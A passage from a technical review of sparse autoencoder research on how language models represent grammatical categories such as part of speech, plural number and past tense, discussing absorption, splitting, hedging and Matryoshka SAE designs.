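The result suggests that the small noun set at layer 2 of Llama-3-8B may include a dense latent for meaningful words, though nobody has compared the two models' latents. Such a latent would cover most nouns, but would also fire on verbs and adjectives. The result also shows that a sparsity penalty doesn't always eliminate a broad distinction. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 and trained new SAEs on what remained, hardly any dense latents appeared at either of two widths. They infer that the density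 comes from the model's activations. However, they explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features.

### A grammar with sixty words

In natural English, it is hard to tell whether latents overlap because of the SAE or because the language is untidy. An artificial grammar makes this easier to tell. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, built a simple fragment of English with ten each of nouns, pronouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and conjunctions. A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and conjunctions can join phrases of the same kind. The grammar has no agreement or inflection, so it can't be used to study number or tense.

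One study trained small transformers, with two layers and vectors of 128 numbers, until over 99% of the sentences they generated were grammatical. It then trained SAEs with between 128 and 1,024 latents. The widest SAE had seventeen latents for every word in the language, but single latents still matched whole parts of speech almost perfectly. The correlation between a latent's activation and the category was 0.999 for adverbs, 0.985 for adjectives, 0.964 for verbs and 0.932 for conjunctions.

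The sparsity limit probably explains much of this. The SAE that contained these latents could use 128 active latents per token, as many as the vector has dimensions, so absorption offered little benefit. The finding doesn't show that "adjective" would survive at 1,024 latents under a tight limit.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, reused the grammar to compare four types of SAE. They trained their own two-layer transformers on it and fitted SAEs with 256 latents to the vectors halfway through the network. Three types used the standard ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK activations. The fourth, their own SpaDE, measures a vector's distance to a set of learned points and makes the activations on each token add up to 1. They assigned each latent to the part of speech it detected best and checked which latents tended to fire on the same tokens.

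In every SAE type except SpaDE, latents assigned to different parts of speech fired together, though the combination of latents active on a token still largely differed between parts of speech. The best SpaDE latents had an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents had lower F1 scores, which peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech.

Hindupur and colleagues attribute the failures to the shape of the categories. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't isolate a cluster that no flat boundary separates from the rest. A TopK autoencoder uses the same number of latents for every token, but the parts of speech varied over different numbers of dimensions and so needed different numbers of latents. Neither problem involves a parent and a child feature, so latents can cross category boundaries without absorption. This is a second reason not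 to treat the overlaps in Llama-3-8B as evidence of absorption.

The perfect SpaDE scores may not carry over to English grammar in general. The experiment, like the rest of the paper, covers only categories that exclude one another, whereas a word can be both a "noun" and a "plural noun". SpaDE latents also separated words by their position in the sentence more sharply than the other types did, which is a form of splitting, and the paper warns that strong sparsity could make its latents too specialised. The experiment used one width throughout.

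### No width sweep with grammatical labels

Testing whether wider SAEs break up grammatical categories would require applying the same part-of-speech labels to dictionaries of different widths. No study that does this has turned up for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope (a similar collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B) or any other family. Menon and colleagues trained SAEs of four widths on their grammar, but all the part-of-speech latents they list come from the widest. Bondielli and colleagues leave the comparison of several SAEs to future work.

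The closest result covers latents in general, not grammatical ones in particular. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity, which is how often a latent activates on new texts similar to its examples, in 29 Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of about 65,000 and 0.85 to 0.87 at about a million. At a fixed width, it was higher in SAEs with more active latents. Both trends are what one would expect if latents in wider and sparser SAEs have more gaps. But a "noun" latent that had narrowed to animals could still score well, because it would be tested on texts similar to its animal examples.

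GUM's part-of-speech labels and the Gemma Scope SAEs would be enough for a first comparison across widths. At each width, the precision and recall of the best single latent would be more informative than the number of latents needed to cover a category. If recall for "noun" held steady as width grew, one latent would still cover the category. If recall fell while precision stayed high, the next step would be to check which words the latent had stopped firing on, and whether latents specific to those words had absorbed the noun direction. The number of active latents would have to stay the same across widths, because allowing more of them can by itself bring back a general latent.

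## Interventions on number and tense

Part-of-speech labels show which latents fire on a category, but a latent can fire on every plural noun and still have no effect on what the model writes. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore counted plural latents by their effect on the next verb. They altered one latent at a time on a noun and measured how much this shifted the model from plural verbs towards singular ones, or the reverse.

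### Scoring a swapped latent

The main model was Pythia-70m, whose activation vectors have 512 dimensions. Its inputs were pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural. Three sets of pairs come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of agreement in the same model. In one set a prepositional phrase follows the subject ("The man in the park"), and in another a relative clause does ("The man that the dog sees"). In the third, the subject of the next verb is the noun inside the relative clause ("The man that the dog").

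Solinsky and Pakhomov scored number preference using 367 verbs whose singular and plural forms are single tokens, instead of comparing "is" and "are". Those two words also form the progressive, as in "is running", so a latent that affects the progressive could be mistaken for a number latent. The researchers also left out forms that are often nouns, such as "houses". For each verb, they took the logarithm of the ratio between the singular and plural probabilities, then summed these values across verbs, giving less weight to verbs that the model was unlikely to produce. They also penalized any swap that changed how likely the verbs were overall. A higher total, $B$, means a stronger preference for singular verbs.

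To test a latent, they ran the plural sentence but gave the latent the value it has in the singular sentence. The singularising strength is the share of the gap between the two sentences that this swap closes:

$$\frac{B(\text{plural, swapped}) - B(\text{plural})}{B(\text{singular}) - B(\text{plural})}$$

Suppose $B$ is 3 for "The dog in the park" and 0 for "The dogs in the park". If the swap raises $B$ for the plural sentence to 1.5, the strength is 0.5. The pluralising strength is calculated the same way in the other direction, by inserting the plural value into the singular sentence.

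### Eight plural latents in Pythia-70m

Solinsky and Pakhomov applied this test to the embedding layer, where a token's vector doesn't yet depend on the rest of the sentence. A latent there amounts to a list of words with a value for each, which makes it easy to see how a dictionary has divided a category. They used a Matryoshka SAE, a design meant to preserve general latents.

All eight latents with a strength of at least 0.2 on the relative-clause sentences have higher values on plural nouns than on singular ones.

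| Latent | Singularising strength | Pluralising strength | Words with the highest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0.64 | 0.21 | not described |
| 365 | 0.55 | 0.11 | arts, learning and religion: "songs", "poets", "churches" |
| 1173 | 0.53 | 0.13 | concrete objects: "lamps", "cameras", "qubits" |
| 108 | 0.53 | 0.11 | people and their groups: "men", "children", "farmers" |

The singularising strengths of the other four ranged from 0.20 to 0.45. The same eight latents passed the cutoff on the prepositional-phrase sentences, and seven of them passed it on the sentences with the verb inside the clause.

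This looks like the splitting row in the running example, with "children" under one latent and "qubits" under another. The division isn't clean, though, because at least nine words, including "students", "teachers" and "artists", are near the top for both the people latent and the arts latent. The arts latent also has high values on "Davies" and "Richards", which are surnames ending in "s", so it may partly track spelling.

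The descriptions may also exaggerate how much the latents differ. Annotators who described latents from examples for Marks and colleagues often named a topic even where "plural nouns" would have been the better label. For example, someone who sees "farmers", "voters" and "teachers" will think of people before plurals.

It also isn't clear that growth caused the division. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained only one embedding dictionary per model, so their results don't show whether a smaller one for Pythia-70m would have had a single plural latent.

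### Eight latents or one direction

The eight average strengths on the relative-clause sentences add up to 3.6. If the dictionary had split plural nouns cleanly by meaning, each noun would depend on only one latent. Swapping a latent would then affect only its own nouns, and the averages would add up to at most about 1. A typical plural subject must therefore depend on several of these latents.

The choice of sentences suggests the same conclusion. The subjects in Marks and colleagues' examples are people: parents, an athlete, and secretaries. On such sentences, the latent for concrete objects is as strong as the latent for people.

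Solinsky and Pakhomov's definition of a latent's value may explain this. Their notation defines the value as the dot product of the activation vector with the latent's decoder direction. This product is rarely zero, whereas the activation that an SAE's encoder computes is zero for most tokens. They also report that negative values are fairly common, which fits a dot product better than an encoder output.

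If they did compute the values this way, the arithmetic from the "dogs" example predicts strengths near 0.5. Suppose "dog" and "dogs" differ only by the plural direction $p$, of length 1, and that a latent's decoder direction is $(p + m)/\sqrt{2}$, where $m$ stands for "person" or "object" and is at right angles to $p$. The value of the latent then differs by $1/\sqrt{2}$ between the two words. Swapping it subtracts

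$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{p + m}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{p + m}{2},$$

which removes half of the plural. In general, a latent whose cosine similarity with $p$ is $c$ removes a share $c^2$. This holds for every noun, including nouns on which the encoder leaves the latent off. The strengths in the table would then correspond to similarities of about 0.7 to 0.8, if the model's preference for singular verbs changes in proportion to the amount of plural removed.

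On this reading, the eight latents all contain the same plural direction, each mixed with a different meaning. Absorption gives the decoders of specific latents this form, but it also requires a general latent that doesn't fire on some plurals. The swap test couldn't reveal these gaps, because it would change the verb even where the latent doesn't fire. Running the encoder on a list of plural nouns would show which of the eight fire on "children" and which on "qubits".

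The test could also help decide whether small dictionaries merge distinct plural features or large ones split a single plural feature, but Solinsky and Pakhomov report averages over sentence pairs, which don't show whether the effect depends on the noun.

### One main latent in Gemma and Llama

Solinsky and Pakhomov then trained Matryoshka SAEs on the embedding layers of two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their quick gradient-based search for promising latents missed important ones in these models, so they tested every latent in both dictionaries. Latent 533 was the strongest in Gemma on all three types of sentence, and latent 440 was the strongest in Llama.

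| | Pythia-70m | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in an activation vector | 512 | 2,304 | 4,096 |
| Latents in the embedding SAE | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| Latents per number in the vector | 16 | 7 | 8 |
| Latents that passed, prepositional phrase | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Latents that passed, relative clause | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Latents that passed, verb inside the clause | 7 | 2 | 3 |
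| Two highest singularising strengths, relative clause | 0.64, 0.55 | 0.56, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.21 |

The difference doesn't depend on the cutoff. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves six latents for Pythia-70m on the relative-clause sentences and one for each of the larger models.

Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the representation of number becomes simpler as models grow, and they are optimistic that their method will scale. Their comparison can't establish that the representation becomes simpler, because the model, the dictionary width and the ratio of width to vector size all change together. Pythia-70m has the smallest dictionary but not the fewest plural latents, so the number of latents in the dictionary doesn't explain the splitting. But its dictionary is about twice as large as the others relative to the size of its vectors, and this alone might produce more splitting.

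The article also gives inconsistent widths for Pythia-70m. It gives 8,192 latents for the Matryoshka SAEs and calls this 8 times the vector size, but it is 16 times. It gives 32,768 latents for the ordinary TopK SAEs and calls this 32 times the vector size, but 32 times would be 16,384, the figure in the appendix. All of these latent counts are at least 16 times the vector size.

The small vectors could also matter because 512 dimensions leave less room for separate directions than 2,304 or 4,096. More decoder directions in Pythia-70m will therefore overlap with the plural direction, and several latents could affect the verb even if only one represents the plural. Training dictionaries of several widths on one of the larger models would show whether latent 533 or 440 stays dominant as the width increases.

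### Latents with the same effect

Some latents in Pythia-70m seem to be near-duplicates rather than separate parts of a category. In the first layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, latents 134 and 829 both have higher values on plural nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov found only minor differences between the two latents' effects on later latents. In the last layer, latents 966 and 993 both promote plural verbs and were active together in every context. The researchers suspect that their SAEs spuriously split single features in two.

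Sparsity normally discourages duplicates, but the TopK SAEs in this study allowed 32 active latents per vector. That may be more than one word needs in the first layer, so a duplicate could go unpenalized. Two latents that look like duplicates could also be a split that the swap test can't detect. If their decoder directions were similar, the dot products would give them similar values and similar effects even if their encoders fired on different words.

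The number of latents found also depends on the search method. With the gradient method, Solinsky and Pakhomov found three first-layer plural latents (47, 134 and 829) on two types of sentence, but only latent 134 when the verb was inside the clause. When they swapped the full values in that third type of sentence, the other two latents also had strong effects. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be quite different from the effect of a realistic one.

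Marks and colleagues had counted the latents in agreement circuits two years earlier. They trained 19 SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-70m, one on the embeddings and three in each of the six layers. A node in their circuits is either one latent at one word position or the reconstruction error of one SAE, and they kept every node whose estimated effect on the verb exceeded a threshold. The circuit for agreement across a relative clause had 86 nodes, an average of fewer than five per SAE, and some of them detect the start of the clause instead of grammatical number.

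Only a few latents in any one dictionary could have the same role. Marks and colleagues grouped latents by role, such as detecting the subject's number or promoting a verb form, but a group can include latents from different layers. The same plural information passes from layer to layer, and each layer has its own dictionary, so two latents for "plural subject" at different layers are not evidence of splitting. Solinsky and Pakhomov make a similar point about their verb latents, several of which they would assign to the output vocabulary rather than to the layer where they found them.

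The circuit with 86 nodes also accounts for only 21% of the model's performance on those sentences. Averaged over four types of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained half. *RelP* (2025) repeats these figures using a different method of estimating effects, but it uses the same SAEs, so it doesn't show that another dictionary would need as few nodes. The count also omits the information about grammatical number that lies outside the latents. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the main activation vectors, the model's performance dropped severely.

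### Plural latents for different sentence structures

In later layers, the division follows syntax instead of word meaning. Pythia-70m uses latent 429 in the fifth layer's attention output to produce plural verbs only when other words separate the subject from the verb. When the verb directly follows its subject, the model uses other latents, some of them in the fifth layer's MLP.

After a plural subject, latent 429 also fires on every word of the relative clause that follows, including words that aren't nouns. This can cause mistakes after phrases such as "The boys that the mother", where the next verb should agree with "mother". Setting the latent to the value it takes after a singular subject makes singular verbs more likely there. If the latent were scored against part-of-speech labels, most of its activity would count as false positives, although the latent encodes the subject's number.

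Latent 961 in the same layer's MLP shows why an effect under intervention isn't enough to establish that the model uses a latent for subject-verb agreement. Raising its value at the end of a relative-clause sentence strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. But Solinsky and Pakhomov found that its ordinary values followed the number of the noun inside the clause, not of the main subject. In "The men that the dog sees", the model therefore doesn't use it to choose the plural verb for "men". They now also require that a latent take clearly different values in the two kinds of sentence without any intervention.

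There was less fragmentation in individual attention heads, which copy information from one word to another. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained a small SAE on what each head copies. On the relative-clause sentences, a single latent accounted for more than half of the effect in about 54% of the links they traced. They abandoned a similar analysis of how heads choose which word to copy from, because its latents did no better than random directions in a control. Ablating a latent weakened one important link by more than half for 11.0% of the latents, compared with 11.6% for random directions.

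The embedding results are better supported. Solinsky and Pakhomov tested every embedding latent in Pythia-70m, Gemma and Llama, and only a handful out of thousands passed the cutoff, so an arbitrary direction seldom changes the verb.

### Plural is marked, singular is mostly the default

Almost all the number latents that Solinsky and Pakhomov found have higher values on plural nouns. In the embedding layers, the only exception was latent 5548 in Llama, which passed the cutoff on one type of sentence with a strength of 0.32. In Pythia-70m, they found latents that mark singular nouns only when they used a fourth collection of longer sentences.

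They conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. Linguists describe English similarly, since "dogs" has an ending and "dog" has none. Pythia-70m's handling of verbs fits this account. One latent of the output vocabulary favours singular verbs by default, and plural nouns mainly suppress it.

The SAE itself could produce much of this pattern. Suppose 70% of nouns in a text are singular, and the model represents number symmetrically, as $+p$ for plural and $-p$ for singular. An SAE can include $-p$ in its constant offset and use one latent to add $2p$ for plurals. That latent fires on 30% of nouns, whereas a latent for singulars would fire on 70%. Sparsity therefore favours a latent for the rarer value, even if the model represents both equally strongly.

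Better evidence comes from comparing the two strengths. For the four strongest plural latents on the relative-clause sentences in Pythia-70m, removing a latent's contribution has about three to five times the effect of adding it. Latent 533 in Gemma shows a smaller difference (0.56 for removing and 0.26 for adding). One would expect this asymmetry if the model chose a plural verb only when the plural signal was strong enough, because losing part of the signal would then matter more than gaining part of it. But in Llama, adding has a larger effect than removing (0.69 against 0.46), so the asymmetry is not a general property of language models.

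A "singular noun" latent may not exist at any dictionary width. A search for one would probably return a different latent, such as one for common nouns, and its failures to fire on some singular nouns could be mistaken for absorption. "Plural noun" is a safer category for testing what happens as the dictionary grows.

### Past tense

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on tense in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, a study of whether languages share grammatical latents. They trained SAEs on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and the multilingual Aya-23-8B, with eight latents per activation dimension (32,768 for Llama).

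To find latents, they trained a linear probe for each grammatical property and language, using annotated sentences in up to 23 languages. They then estimated how much each latent contributed to the probe's output and kept the top 32. These lists overlapped across languages by up to 50%, measured as the number of shared latents divided by the number that appear on either list. At 50%, two lists of 32 share about 21 latents.

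Brinkmann and colleagues show one shared latent that fires on past-tense text in several languages and another that fires on plural nouns in several languages. So a general past-tense latent can exist in a dictionary of this size. It isn't the only latent that represents the past, however. For most of the properties they studied, they found several latents that matter in nearly all languages.

Brinkmann and colleagues ablated these latents and retested the probes. Removing every latent shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' average performance on Llama to 61%, near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%. These averages cover all the grammatical properties, but they suggest that a fairly small group of general latents holds most of what a probe can detect.

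The probes are a weak test for gaps in a latent's coverage, however, because they used the sum of the activation vectors over a whole sentence. If the past-tense latent fires on "walked" and "was" but not on "went", the probe will often still classify a sentence with "went" correctly because the sentence contains another past-tense verb. Finding absorption would require measuring the latent's recall verb by verb, with irregular forms like "went" counted separately from forms in "-ed".

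Brinkmann and colleagues also steered the model with single latents. They had it translate between English, French, German and Turkish while setting one latent for tense, gender or number to a multiple of its highest observed value. They used the probes to check whether the translation had changed, for example from present to past tense. Changing one latent was often enough and seldom affected the other properties, but for some properties it often failed. They also had to tune the values for each property and language, typically to outside the normal range, which sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

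A successful flip shows that the latent's decoder direction includes the tense, but not whether the latent fires wherever it should. A latent for "went" that had absorbed the past-tense feature would also include the past-tense direction, so raising its activation far enough might put other verbs into the past. Failures are equally hard to interpret. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some latents with a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote, which they attribute to a difference between representing a property and using it to generate text.

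*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) prompts the model for "the past tense of the word" followed by a verb, so the latents it finds represent a request to transform a word. It concludes that information about such requests is very widely distributed over layers and latents. This conclusion does not directly apply to a latent that marks "walked" as past tense in ordinary text.

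Like the embedding dictionaries for number, Brinkmann and colleagues' dictionaries have a single width for each model, so the past-tense latent shows only that one latent can still represent the category in a dictionary of 32,768. Their sentence pairs could support a stricter test. One pair contrasts "When Mary is in the bed, she" with "When Mary was in the bed, she", which the model should continue with "sleeps" and "slept" respectively. Swapping each latent's value between "is" and "was", at several widths, would show whether one latent still controls the tense of the next verb as the dictionary grows or whether several share the effect.

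## Matryoshka autoencoders and the recovery of coarse categories

The plural latents that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in embedding layers came from Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed this design in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* so that a large dictionary could keep the general latents of a small one. It greatly reduces absorption on the first-letter test, but there is much less evidence that it recovers a category such as "plural noun".

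### One dictionary, several reconstructions

The latents of a Matryoshka SAE have a fixed order, and a list of sizes defines nested prefixes of that order. Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

1. The encoder computes activations for the whole dictionary, and a rule such as BatchTopK decides which latents stay on.
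2. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the active latents in the first prefix alone, then from those in the second prefix, and so on up to the full dictionary.
3. The loss adds up the squared errors of all these reconstructions.

If $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}.$$

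The last term, which ordinary TopK training also uses, revives latents that have stopped firing. If the list contains only the full size, the result is an ordinary SAE. Versions with an L1 penalty add a penalty term for each prefix. With five prefixes, training took about 50% longer.

Latents in the first group are used in all five reconstructions and those in the last group in only one, so training tends to put latents that often reduce the error in the early groups. In another of Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs, with 36,864 latents, an average of 32 latents were active per token, and 22 of these (69%) were among the first 2,304 (6% of the dictionary).

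### Why "plural noun" should stay on

Let the vector for "dogs" again be $p + w$, where $p$ is the plural direction, $w$ is the rest of the word, and both have length 1. Suppose the "plural noun" latent is in the first prefix and the "dogs" latent is not.

| What happens on "dogs" | Error, first prefix | Error, full dictionary | Sum | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both latents fire | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
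| "Dogs" absorbs the plural | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE minimizes only the full-dictionary error, which is zero with or without absorption, so training favors absorption because it is sparser. In a Matryoshka SAE, absorption raises the summed error by 1, because the first prefix has no other latent to represent the plural. If the "dogs" latent is in the last of five groups, four reconstructions omit the plural and the extra error is 4. Absorption still frees a place in the BatchTopK budget, but this lowers the loss only if another latent could use the place to reduce the summed errors by more than absorption raises them.

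Under an L1 penalty, a little absorption should remain. Suppose there are two prefixes and the "dogs" latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the plural. The first prefix's error rises by $\delta^2$, while the two L1 penalties together fall by about $2\lambda\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, so the loss is lowest when $\delta$ is close to $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the "plural noun" latent would still supply about 90% of the plural on "dogs", whereas in an ordinary SAE it would supply none.

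This protection only works when the two latents are on opposite sides of a prefix boundary. If "plural noun" and the latent for a common word such as "people" are both in the first prefix, no smaller reconstruction gets worse when "people" absorbs the plural, so the incentive for absorption is the same as in an ordinary SAE with 2,048 latents. A first prefix of that size has room for many common words. Under the Zipf assumption used earlier, the fifty most common of 10,000 plural nouns make up 46% of plural tokens.

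Grammatical categories also nest more than two levels deep. "Noun" contains "plural noun", which contains "dogs", so protecting both general latents from absorption takes two prefix boundaries, one between each pair of adjacent levels. If "noun" and "plural noun" share the first prefix, the dictionary could have a reliable plural detector and a "noun" latent that doesn't fire on any plural.

### Toy trees and children's stories

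Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data. They built 20-dimensional vectors from 20 features, each with its own direction, arranged in a tree so that a child could occur only when its parent did. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 latents each. In the ordinary SAE, the parents' latents stayed off when a child was present, and the children's decoder directions resembled their parents'. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parents' latents fired whichever child was present, and each decoder direction nearly matched one true feature.

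The conditions were favourable because each feature was either on or off and there was one latent per feature. The training details also list, for the Matryoshka SAE alone, a control that steered the number of active latents towards the true average of 1.23, so some of its advantage may come from having the right sparsity. Each training step drew ten prefix sizes at random instead of using fixed ones, so the result didn't depend on fixed boundaries happening to fall in the right places.

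The next test used a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Bussmann and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs of six widths from 30 to 10,000. At width 300, one latent fired on "she", "her" and "girl" and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". At width 1,000, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had a latent for female words in general, another that fired on female names without gaps, and separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

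This is their closest example to grammar, since "she" and "her" differ from "he" and "him" in grammatical gender. But it is one chosen case, and they don't report the latent's recall.

### Gemma 2 2B

For the larger test, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 500 million tokens, at five sparsity levels. They compared them with six other designs from SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, all trained on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs compared as follows.

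| Measure, width 65,536 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption but explained two points less variance. This is to be expected, since absorption lets an SAE use fewer active latents. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, it predicted the next token about as well with the Matryoshka SAEs as with the others, especially at higher L0.

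They also scored the SAEs on 35 probing tasks, each a yes-or-no question about a text, such as one about its language or its writer's profession. They averaged each latent's activation over the text and used the single best latent to answer. The Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every sparsity level and beat all the other designs at low L0. They also led on two tests of whether removing a few latents disrupts one concept without disturbing others. A language model's descriptions of Matryoshka latents predicted when the latents fired about as well as its descriptions of BatchTopK latents did.

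A meta-SAE trained on decoder directions explained 55% of their variance in an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary of 36,864 latents, and 42% in a Matryoshka dictionary of the same width. This drop is consistent with the intended effect of the nested losses. If a separate latent represents the plural, the "dogs" and "tables" latents no longer both include it, so they have less in common. The drop could also come from the latents sharing less of other content, such as topic.

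Matryoshka SAEs showed no benefit on a model trained only on chess games, where the true features are known and describe the state of the board. They did about as well as other designs up to an L0 of about 150 and somewhat worse above it. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that they did worse because the model's activation vectors have only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents is a large number by comparison. Board features may also nest less than word features do.

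### What SAEBench's score counts

The absorption rates of 0.05 and 0.49 are not directly comparable with those in Chanin and colleagues' original study, where averages reached roughly a third. SAEBench measures how much of the information about the letter comes from other latents and doesn't use ablation, and the SAEs were also different.

In the leakage predicted above for an L1 penalty, a word latent supplies about a tenth of the general direction. That would fall below SAEBench's threshold of 0.4, so a score near zero doesn't rule out this leakage.

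Bussmann and colleagues also compared SAEs with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, averaging over three sparsity levels. As width increased, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse.

The standard prefixes of Matryoshka SAEs are fixed fractions of the dictionary, starting at 1/32, so the first prefix grows from 128 latents at width 4,096 to 2,048 at width 65,536. This might explain why absorption still rises slightly with width in these SAEs, since a larger first prefix has more room for word latents that can absorb a general latent in the same prefix.

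### Hedging in the inner prefixes

Shrinking the first prefix would leave less room for such words, but a dictionary can also be too narrow. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso describe how, when a dictionary has too few latents for the features in the data, a latent for one feature mixes in part of any correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

Suppose the first prefix has one latent for plurals, and 40% of plural nouns, such as "farmers" and "voters", also carry a feature for groups of people with a direction $g$ of length 1. This feature occurs nowhere else and has no latent in the prefix. If the plural latent's decoder points exactly along $p$, it reconstructs "lamps" correctly (ignoring the word's own direction) but leaves an error of 1 on "farmers", for an average error of 0.4. The best single direction, $p + g/2$ scaled to length 1, leaves an error of 0.2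 on both words, so blending the two features halves the average error.

In its main experiment of this kind, *Feature Hedging* trained an SAE with a single latent on two features, a general one and a specific one that accompanied it 20% of the time. The latent contained the specific feature at about a quarter of the strength of the general one. The calculation used for "farmers" gives 0.24 here, so it seems to capture the cause. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it includes the specific feature.

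Hedging can also occur when features are correlated but not nested. When the second feature was more likely in the presence of the first, a latent blended the two under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When the second feature was less likely in the presence of the first, the latent subtracted part of the second, whatever the penalty. Both kinds of correlation are common in grammar. For example, "singular noun" and "plural noun" exclude each other, so a plural latent in a narrow prefix might contain some of the singular direction with a minus sign.

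To measure hedging in real models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unmodified copy. If an old latent had been hedging, part of its decoder direction should move to a new latent. They measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones, beyond what 64 random directions would show. They used the decoder because absorption by a new latent should change only the encoder of the general latent. Over widths from 128 to 65,536, the shift was largest at 4,096 and below, and it never reached zero. One new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

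Hedging is severe in a first prefix of 2,048 latents, so *Feature Hedging* describes Matryoshka SAEs as reducing absorption but increasing hedging.

Absorption stops the plural latent from firing on some plural nouns, while hedging makes it fire more strongly on some than on others. The blended latent in the example would have an activation of 1.34 on "farmers" and 0.89 on "lamps", so its recall could still be complete. But a person who labelled it from its strongest examples would see only groups of people and might call it a "people" latent. A high activation threshold would also exclude the weaker activations, so the latent would miss plurals such as "lamps".

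### Balancing the prefixes

Absorption puts a negative copy of the specific feature into the general latent's encoder, and hedging puts in a positive one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso use this to set one against the other. Their balance Matryoshka SAE multiplies the loss of each prefix by a weight $\beta_m$, so that the inner prefixes can count for less:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \big( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}_m \big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}},$$

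where $\mathcal{S}_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents. They tested it on artificial data with one parent and three children, giving the parent's latent a prefix to itself. With an inner weight of zero the SAE absorbed, and when the inner prefix trained without regard to the rest of the dictionary, it hedged. At a weight of 0.25 the SAE recovered the four features almost perfectly.

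On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they used prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and set each prefix's loss weight to a constant multiple of the next larger prefix's weight. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary SAE and a multiplier of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. Across ten training runs per setting, a multiplier of about 0.75 beat both on splitting, probing and one of the concept-removal tests, and kept most of the standard Matryoshka SAE's gain on absorption. They could not explain why higher multipliers did better on the other concept-removal test, which is supposed to measure the same thing.

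Bussmann and colleagues had tried something similar, weighting each prefix by the number of latents it adds. Their groups normally roughly double in size, so this is close to a multiplier of 0.5. This weighting improved Gemma's next-token predictions but made absorption worse. Together, the two results suggest that the inner prefixes need only a modest reduction in weight.

However, no single set of weights can suit every category. How much a latent hedges depends on how often its children occur, and Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso show that one weight sometimes can't cancel both errors for every child. They suggest learning a weight for each latent, but none of these studies tests this. "Plural noun" has thousands of children, from "people" to "qubits", so a weight that suits the common ones might not suit the rare ones.

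Prefix sizes are also a design choice. Bussmann and colleagues found that three prefixes gave more absorption than five. Ten gave slightly less, but next-token prediction got worse and descriptions fit the latents less well. When they drew the sizes at random during training, the scores were similar or slightly worse. The exact sizes therefore hardly affect the average score, but they could still matter for a single category, because they determine whether "noun", "plural noun" and "people" fall on different sides of a prefix boundary.

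### A reusable core

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) addresses another weakness, that separate training runs may learn different latents. The method builds up a small core of latents that are used in every prefix's reconstruction.

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE whose smallest reconstruction uses the current core and the first group of other latents.
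2. Score each latent in that reconstruction by its activation multiplied by how sensitive the model's next-token loss is to its direction.
3. Keep the fewest latents that account for 90% of the total score. These become the next core.
4. Restart training with only the core's encoder directions carried over and frozen. Everything else, including the whole decoder, starts from random values.

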